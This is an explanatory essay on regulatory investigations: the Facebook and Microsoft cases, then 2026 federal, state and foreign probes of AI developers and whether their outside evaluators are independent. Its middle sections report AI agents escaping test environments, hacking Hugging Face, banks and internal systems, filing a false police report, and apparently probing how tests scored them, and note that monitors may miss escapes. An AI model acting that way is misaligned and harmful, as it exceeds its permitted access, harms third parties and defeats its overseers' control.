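Whether the order improved Facebook's practices is disputed. In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then Meta, of violating the order and of misleading parents about whom their children could message. The agency proposed to bar Meta from profiting from data about users under 18, and Meta challenged the move in court. If the accusation is correct, a $5 billion fine was not enough to secure compliance. The settlement also did not protect Meta from other kinds of case. The FTC sued it under antitrust law in December 2020, although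 a judge ruled for Meta in November 2025.

The effect on competitors is even less clear. Meta has to maintain a compliance programme that most competitors do not need. But it responded to the scandal by restricting outside developers' access to its users' data, which protected users but may also have hindered companies that might have grown into competitors.

### Did the Microsoft case open the market?

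An antitrust case is meant to change the target's position against its competitors. American officials began investigating Microsoft in 1990, settled a first case in 1994 and brought a much larger one on 18 May 1998. They accused the company of illegally protecting its operating system monopoly, mainly by using Windows to push aside Netscape's web browser. Regulation, a Cato Institute magazine, objected that the Justice Department replaced its original claims with novel legal theories as the evidence emerged.

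In 2000 a judge ordered the break-up of Microsoft. An appeals court cancelled the break-up in 2001 but agreed that the company had broken the law. The settlement that followed made Microsoft share technical information and let computer makers promote competing software, and a court supervised its compliance until 2011. The settlement included no fine, but Microsoft later paid $750 million to AOL, which had bought Netscape, and almost $2 billion to Sun Microsystems to end their disputes with it.

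If Microsoft had been harming other computer companies, news of action against it should have raised their share prices. Bittlingmayer and Hazlett (2000), in *DOS Kapital*, tested this with an index of 159 computer companies that excluded Microsoft. They found 29 reports of federal enforcement action between 1991 and 1997 that were accompanied by a fall in the index. The average loss was more than $1 billion, or about $6 million per company. On eight occasions when enforcement was set back, the index rose.

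Bittlingmayer and Hazlett concluded that investors rejected the combined claim that Microsoft was behaving anticompetitively and that enforcement would make the industry more efficient. Share prices alone don't show which part investors doubted. They may have thought Microsoft guilty but expected the government's remedy to make matters worse.

The index also mixed Microsoft's competitors with companies that depended on it, such as those that wrote programs for Windows. If enforcement news lowered the value of the dependent companies by $2 billion and raised the value of the competitors by $1 billion, the index would still fall. It couldn't include companies that did not yet exist, such as Google, which started in 1998 and went public in 2004. The study ends in 1997, so it doesn't cover investors' reactions to the main case.

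People who think the case opened the market often point to Google. Microsoft could have used Windows and its browser to obstruct Google's search engine, as it had obstructed Netscape, but it would have risked a return to court. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the case had distracted him, and that without it people would be using Microsoft's phone software instead of Google's Android. If he was right, the investigation cost Microsoft far more than its payments to AOL and Sun. But he was explaining one of his company's worst failures, and had reason to prefer blaming the lawsuit to blaming the product.

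Sceptics can reply that the case came too late for Netscape, whose browser never recovered. Microsoft's browser had more than 90 per cent of the market in the early 2000s, after the courts ruled against the company. The growth of the web and of smartphones might have ended Windows' dominance anyway. Nobody can observe the same decade without the lawsuit, so the claim that the case opened the market is plausible but unproven.

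### What an AI developer would try to influence

Routine checks of hazardous workplaces and banks usually improved safety or reduced risk, and did no measurable harm to the companies. The heavy losses came in cases of exposed misconduct, so they don't show that investigation itself is expensive. The evidence is thinnest on companies that investigators cleared and on effects on competitors. Because the studies mostly cover injuries, loans and accounts, it is uncertain how far their findings apply to the agencies now investigating AI developers.

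If AI developers resemble the firms in these studies, they will worry more about publicity than about fines. Karpoff and colleagues found larger reputational losses at firms that relied more on unwritten commitments. A frontier developer relies on them heavily because its customers must trust it with confidential data and can't inspect its models. Company lawyers told a former director of OSHA that their clients feared being named in a press release more than being fined, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy.

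A company trying to weaken an investigation would therefore gain most by keeping it secret or ending it quickly. When the government's first public statement about an accounting case also announced its resolution, shares fell by an average of 6.7 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when the case was still open. The quickly settled cases were probably less serious, so the difference exaggerates the value of a fast settlement. But even a small part of that difference would be worth more to a large developer than most fines. Secrecy would also harm the public if it kept other developers from learning which faults to fix.

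## What have investigations of AI developers done so far?

By early December 2026, American officials had subpoenaed frontier developers, demanded testimony from executives and filed several lawsuits, but no court had ruled on the main allegations. Some of the cases concern chatbots that allegedly harmed users, especially children. Others concern AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) that escaped from tests and entered other organisations' computers.

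In July, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents* describes similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed one hack and attributed it to a mistake by Irregular, the outside company that ran the test.

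### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official confirmed the investigation on 30 September. CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that, according to the official, the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, already had concerns before the Hugging Face attack made the matter more urgent.

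The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Congress has set no safety standards for frontier models, so the FTC has to show that the incidents meet one of these definitions. Deception is easier to prove against a company that promised secure tests than against one that promised nothing, so a case based on broken promises could lead developers to say less about safety.

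On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which compel a company to produce evidence before any lawsuit. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials would let FTC staff compare the companies' promises with their conduct. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, whom it did not name. The FTC said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but wouldn't confirm whether anyone at OpenAI had. By 4 November it had announced no legal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

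A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the agency must ask a federal court to enforce it, which takes time. Ferguson warned in June that companies that ignore a subpoena may face a lawsuit anyway if the agency has enough evidence, as Vasant (2026) reported in *US FTC's Ferguson warns of consequences if companies ignore subpoenas*. That threat is more credible if the FTC can get evidence from someone else.

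The nonprofit evaluator METR could be such a source, because both OpenAI and Anthropic have used it to analyse incidents. The FTC plans to demand information from METR too. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes METR as a subject of the investigation, but an agency can also demand records from a witness it does not suspect. METR's records might reveal something missing from a developer's reply. The demand could also make developers more cautious about what they show evaluators, if they expect government lawyers to read the evaluators' notes.

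Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites ABC's observation that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties. But the agency usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice unless the company also broke a specific rule, such as the one on children's privacy. It can obtain an order restricting the company's future conduct and seek fines if the company violates that order, as the agency did with Facebook. A first case over escaped agents would therefore be more likely to end in new duties, such as regular outside assessments, than in a large fine.

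Ferguson has suggested that developers who instruct agents in security tests should be liable for any hacks that result, and said that logs showed the agents were following instructions. OpenAI has described "dangerous actions that no human directed". Both accounts could be accurate if staff gave the agents a hacking task and the agents chose a target that nobody had authorised. Ferguson's statements don't suggest leniency, but a chairman who announces his view of the cause early may find it harder to accept contrary evidence.

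He also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a federal body that Trump created in October. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* judged that body more concerned with helping American industry lead than with regulating it. Koenig's *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (2026) reports that Ferguson told Congress in April that the FTC should not become a general AI regulator. The FTC has five seats but only two members, both Republicans. Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires* reports that Trump's nominee for a third seat, Chris Mufarrige, already runs the agency's consumer protection work. At his confirmation hearing, he suggested that the FTC was also looking into Google's use of AI search features in schools.

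### What happened to the FTC's earlier inquiries

In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a long demand for information about its data security and false statements ChatGPT had generated about people. The FTC announced no charge or settlement in the next two years. The agency often closes investigations without announcing it, so this one may have ended.

The FTC can also order companies to supply information for a study, without suspecting them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to order Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. A staff report a year later described how such partnerships could affect competition. In September 2025 the agency issued similar orders about chatbots and children. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the commissioners approved them unanimously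 and said they wanted to protect children while supporting American leadership in AI. Legislators and competitors can learn some of what officials found from a published study, even if nobody is charged, but they may learn nothing from an investigation that ends quietly.

### State investigations and lawsuits

State attorneys general have moved faster than the FTC. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, alleging that the company's product had caused real-world harm. On 12 June New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Hoodline (2026) reports that the states asked for records including product road maps and tests. On 14 October eight attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about ChatGPT's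 safety.

After the Hugging Face attack, Iowa led about 15 states in demanding an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Forkast reports that their letter covered unreleased models, safety policies and testing procedures, and warned OpenAI that courts could punish it for failing to preserve documents. That warning is useful even if no lawsuit follows, because test logs take up a lot of storage and companies routinely delete old files.

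California has gone furthest over the escaped agents. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena later that month and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets a court order someone to remove a danger to the community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs of escape for weeks and misled the public about its safeguards. He also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests.

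California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. Counting one violation for each of a million misled users would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion. A court-ordered change to OpenAI's testing could matter more than either sum.

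Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had engaged constructively and that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Disputes over what a subpoena covers are common, and Bonta sued only about seven weeks after serving his. The lawsuit gives him another way to get the records, since a judge can order OpenAI to produce them.

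In September Bonta said he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If both companies had similar faults and only OpenAI had to change its tests, Anthropic would gain an advantage without lobbying for it. But the evidence may differ between the two, and an attorney general with limited staff may reasonably begin with the more serious case.

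California has strong reasons to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta had already let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit company in 2025 in return for a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

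In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups urged Bonta to revisit that agreement, saying it protected neither OpenAI's charitable mission nor its charitable assets (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). Bonta's lawsuit is evidence that neither the state's finances nor his earlier agreement with OpenAI has captured his office, though the terms of any settlement would be a better test.

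Two days after Bonta sued, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies she did not name over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* notes that such an investigation doesn't necessarily lead to charges.

With so many states involved, a developer can't escape scrutiny by winning over one official. The drawback is that different offices may ask for the same records in different forms. A federal law that preempted state enforcement would remove this duplication, but the company would then have far fewer officials to win over.

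### Congress, Brussels and Canberra

Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. A Senate inquiry can produce hearings, a public report and ideas for new laws, but it can't impose a fine. Republicans lose their Senate majority in January, after which Hawley would need Democratic support to issue a subpoena.

Democrats have promised many more investigations once they control both chambers, and Lau and colleagues report that developers' disclosure of safety incidents is on the agenda. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. A special panel could build up expertise, but companies would know exactly which few members to lobby. Companies would find it harder to influence all of several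 committees investigating separately, though each committee may learn too little to challenge a technical answer.

House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence to quickly assess what caused an incident. A caucus can't issue subpoenas, and if its industry contacts work for the developer under scrutiny, that company will shape the first explanation Congress hears.

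The European Commission's AI Office can request information from a developer without accusing it of anything. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing to answer or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, whereas California Attorney General Rob Bonta has to persuade a judge that OpenAI's answers were inadequate. The AI Office doesn't have to publish its requests, so outsiders may not know how fully developers reply.

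Australia became involved when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government health-statistics website. OpenAI said the agent accessed no personal health data. A parliamentary inquiry in Australia can summon witnesses and publish its conclusions, but it can't fine a developer and has little power over executives who stay in California.

The main American inquiries differ most in what they can impose.

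| Inquiry | Power | Main source of evidence | Possible result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Consumer protection law; compulsory demands | Companies' documents and testimony; third parties later | Order on future conduct; fines in some cases | No case announced by 4 November |
| 42 states | Subpoena served by New York | OpenAI's documents | Lawsuits under state law | Served on 12 June |
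| Eight states | Consumer protection laws | OpenAI's conduct and claims about ChatGPT | Remedies under state law | Sued on 14 October |
| California | Unfair competition and public nuisance laws | Public reports; OpenAI's answers to the state | Changes to testing; civil penalties | Sued on 16 November |
| Arizona | Criminal investigation | Includes contacts with banks | Criminal charges | Announced on 18 November |
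| Senator Hawley | Senate oversight | Requests to OpenAI | Hearings and a report; no fines | Opened in September |

### The outside reports on the Hugging Face attack

On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published reports on the attack. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scoring them. These findings help other developers design safer tests and give officials a technical explanation that few of them could have produced.

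METR and Redwood can't issue subpoenas. The agents ran in OpenAI's research environment, so OpenAI held most of the records of what they did, and outsiders needed its consent to see them. An investigator could therefore report accurately on every log it received and still be unable to confirm that it had received them all. Hugging Face's server records could provide a partial check on when and how the agents attacked, but they would not show what the agents did before they reached Hugging Face.

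The scope of a report matters as much as access. METR's report is, according to its title, a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Bonta's case depends mainly on what OpenAI's staff knew about earlier escapes, who decided to continue and whether they followed the company's own policies. Answering those questions would require internal messages and interviews, preferably under oath. A report on a single attack also can't explain the rest of the 80 or more incidents that OpenAI admitted.

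Developers may have no record of some incidents. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on instructions in prompts, to control the models they are testing. If a monitoring system misses a model's escape, employees may never write a report about it. An investigator who asks only for incident reports would then miss it too, so access to a sample of the raw logs would be valuable.

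The outside reports have already been useful to OpenAI. When California sued, Pusateri pointed out that the company had published a technical report and commissioned and published a separate independent one, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. A company that commissions a report usually agrees on its scope beforehand, and the finished report can make further questions seem unnecessary. This doesn't mean METR or Redwood softened a finding. METR's funding and ties to developers raise a separate question about its independence.

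Officials can rely less on the company by using an outside report to decide what to demand. If the FTC obtains METR's copies of the logs, for example, its staff could compare them with OpenAI's and ask about any file that appears in only one set.

### What the companies stand to lose and gain

OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to answer the FTC, but legal exposure is a greater worry. The FTC can share evidence with state investigators who promise to keep it confidential, so a document produced for one case may support another. Arizona's criminal investigation makes testimony riskier still. Employees, unlike companies, can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, and some may now do so in the civil cases too.

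In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. Researchers also cannot measure investors' reaction as they did for Facebook, because neither company had publicly traded shares when the FTC confirmed its investigation. Later valuations reflect too many other factors to show what the investigation cost.

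An investigation can also benefit the company. If the FTC closes the case, the company can tell customers that officials looked and took no action, even though the agency usually says that closing a case does not rule out a violation. A settlement may require only what the company already does. It could also influence how other companies are expected to behave, because lawyers treat FTC settlements as guidance on what the agency expects. Pusateri said OpenAI wanted to work with Bonta's office on "practical safety standards for the entire industry". That could produce good standards, but the company under investigation would be helping to write the rules for its competitors.

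Private pressure on investigators can also affect a case. Lau and colleagues describe the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought many chips from Nvidia. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure. The order of events doesn't prove that Nvidia weakened the case, since moving a case to prosecutors can be a sign that it has become more serious.

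### Does punishing disclosure discourage it?

Much of what the public knows about escaped agents comes from the developers. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model for espionage, and a House committee then asked Dario Amodei to testify, as Keegan reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei asked to testify before Congress about Claude-powered Chinese cyberattack*. OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times became one of the most widely reported parts of California's complaint. A competitor that had kept poorer records, or given Bonta a smaller number, might have attracted less attention.

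A company that cares only about money will report an incident if

R < q × C,

where R is the cost of reporting it, q is the chance that someone else discovers it, and C is the cost if they do. If reporting costs $50 million, hidden incidents cost $400 million when they come out, and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, hiding an incident has an expected cost of $40 million and the company stays silent. It would report if leniency reduced the cost of reporting to $30 million. It would also report if inspections raised the chance of discovery to 15 per cent, because the expected cost of silence would then be $60 million.

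Some incidents are much more likely to be discovered than others. Hugging Face noticed the July attack and told OpenAI about it. But OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to critical systems inside the company, according to Bonta. An incident like that has no outside victim to report it, so leniency for prompt reports would be most useful there. American aviation has a similar arrangement. Pilots avoid a penalty for many unintentional violations if they report them within ten days, but this does not cover accidents or crimes.

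Leniency after a report doesn't give a company a reason to look for incidents. Anthropic had to search 141,000 test runs to find its three hacks, and it could have avoided the bad publicity by not searching. A law would therefore need to require regular searches of test logs and penalize companies that don't do them. If companies that report incidents get lower penalties, victims should still be able to claim compensation so that they don't have to bear the losses themselves.

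So far, developers have continued to disclose incidents despite the investigations. OpenAI published a framework on 16 September that favours disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". In October, after the FTC had confirmed its investigation, Anthropic revealed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide. This is some evidence that fear of punishment has not stopped developers from disclosing incidents, but nobody can count the ones they did not disclose. Both companies also delayed some of their reports, according to Ars Technica, as cited by Infobae.

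Curi reported that the Super Intelligence Force has since told all AI companies to report and fix incidents immediately. But a company may not understand an incident on the first day, and its lawyers will hesitate to sign a statement that could later prove wrong. A short early notice followed by a full report would reduce that problem, provided investigators did not treat honest corrections as evidence of deception.

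## Can auditors hired by AI developers be independent?

Developers decide which of their own incidents to look for and report, and an outside auditor could check those decisions. The six companies that signed the White House Accord agreed on 3 December to have an external auditor monitoring model safety by the end of the month, according to CNA. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards it is supposed to check are in place. Each company also hires its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest even if everyone is honest.

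### How a finding can soften without a bribe

The developer's influence begins with the choice of auditor. Suppose two honest auditors review borderline safety cases. One demands strong evidence and objects to 60 per cent of them, while the other objects to 30 per cent. A developer with a borderline case that knows their reputations can halve its chance of an objection by hiring the second.

An auditor paid by a developer risks losing future income if it publishes a harsh report. An auditor that earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for five more years has $25 million at stake. If a harsh report would cut the chance of keeping the client from 90 per cent to 50 per cent, publishing it would cost the auditor an average of $10 million (0.4 × $25 million). A lost client is harder to replace for an AI auditor than for an accountancy firm, because only a few companies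 train frontier models. Evaluators disagree about whether to accept payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, whereas METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments.

Even an unpaid auditor depends on the developer for access. Anthropic searched 141,000 test runs for hacks. If only three of those runs contained a break-in, an auditor who received 10,000 of them at random would have about a 20 per cent chance of seeing at least one break-in. If the developer picked the 10,000, the auditor might have no chance of seeing any, and could write a report that was accurate in every statement but omitted the break-ins.

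The developer usually reviews an auditor's draft before publication. This lets it correct mistakes and protect secrets, but also bargain over the wording. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. A year earlier, OpenAI also decided which of outside testers' findings were relevant enough to report in its own documents. It said it reported them "where possible and relevant", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

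A footnote to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes these pressures with unusual frankness. The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact their own confidential information or leave the project without any public announcement. METR explained that it relies on good working relationships with companies, and that this affected which redactions it challenged. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. But even if its judgement was perfect, the right to leave silently is a problem, because a company that expected a bad result could have withdrawn without readers knowing.

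Finally, the developer decides whether to invite the auditor back, and by then the two sides know each other well. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko), the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, describes auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks and come to see them as friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls embedding auditors in companies "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million files can be as useless as none. Keeping auditors at a distance would protect their judgement but give them less information to work with.

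Some auditors may also hope for a job with a developer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, notes that two of its contributors have since joined developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who had proposed a system of competing private certifiers, went to OpenAI. These moves show how often developers recruit from the small group of people who design and carry out oversight, though they don't show that either man's advice was biased.

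### What state laws change

California has passed two laws on private assessors, SB 813 on verification bodies and AB 1405 on auditors. SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed it in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct.

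Approving and registering auditors can keep out frauds and help a developer's customers learn an auditor's history. It doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the developer can still choose the most lenient approved auditor. Legal protection for certified developers would make the conflict worse, because certification would then be worth far more to a developer than the auditor's fee.

Illinois's SB 315 makes auditor independence difficult because developers will commission their own audits. The requirement applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, which must also publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI, an auditing institute founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, endorsed the bill. In a pilot with Google, AVERI tested keeping the evaluator's prompts hidden from the company so that it couldn't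 prepare its model for them. This limits one kind of developer influence but does not affect who hires the evaluator.

### Employee-like access, as promised and as delivered

In September, Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic so they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Reuters reported in October that both companies had since sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a later Reuters story carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

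On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the access its own risk teams have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the withheld text. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR separates this team from colleagues working on other Anthropic projects.

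Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic's agreement with the consultancy Accenture fits that principle badly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The companies also sell Claude to large businesses together, so a damaging report could cost Accenture sales as well as fees. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that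 Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better than paying the evaluator directly.

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord. The newsletter thezvi reproduces many of the terms.

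| Assessor | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk teams see them | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material on chemical and biological weapons risk | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for four months | Approved staff contacts; restrictions on reporting what staff say |
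| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions from the largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and tests of their alignment, for six weeks | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers |

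OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. The rule on conversations is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can report it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may still report the refusal, which is a useful protection.

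If employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approach Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessment teams. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article describes largely match Apollo's announcement.

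Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also objected. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. The three are in a dispute with OpenAI over their firing, which concerned how they shared information during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, remaining employees may now hesitate to talk to an assessor.

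The agreements could still produce valuable research. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and METR can set its own priorities within the run it studies. But none of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, a task that Amodei put first in his description of an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's terms for METR are much closer to the September pledges, although Anthropic also wrote them and could withdraw them.

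### Is METR tied to Anthropic?

METR works with both companies and investigated the Hugging Face attack, so its independence matters more than that of most assessors. In September the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that money from Anthropic shares finances METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes his claim but says Protos has not verified it.

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes later estimated the stake at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company. A 0.8 per cent stake would be worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares. Bass alleges that they help to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which in turn support METR. Coefficient's chief executive answered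 that the shares did not go to Coefficient, and Good Ventures' latest available tax filing does not mention Anthropic by name.

Neither organisation appears on METR's list of supporters. The list includes the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the British government's AI Security Institute and several pooled funds, but it is incomplete and gives no amounts. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which had received grants from Open Philanthropy, but that history doesn't establish that money from Anthropic shares funds METR's work today. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. It could largely settle the question by publishing how much each large donor gave and where the money in the pooled funds originally came from.

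METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free model use from AI companies, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer could make METR's work more expensive by withdrawing this free use, and could stop some of the work by withdrawing access to unreleased models.

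The charge about personal ties has stronger evidence, because METR disclosed them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Such ties don't prove that anyone changed a finding, but financial auditors normally have to step aside when a close family member holds a senior position at the client.

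METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, which counts against the idea that Anthropic controls METR. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also found that a survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR reports that one of its employees had earlier spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The footnote to the Frontier Risk Report is better evidence of a problem than the financial links, because in it METR describes how its need for access influenced smaller decisions.

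### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in India provides unusually direct evidence of what happens when a company no longer hires its own auditor. The state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for some factories, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

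The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, continued to hire and pay their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the rest and paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a practice called back-checking. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy in these checks.

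Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, such as soot and dust. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Those who worked under both systems reported more truthfully on factories that had not hired them. The difference therefore came mainly from the incentives rather than the auditors' characters.

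The factories with reformed audits also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, which would move a factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile if the readings followed a bell curve. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the heaviest penalties if the regulator learned how much they polluted. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state.

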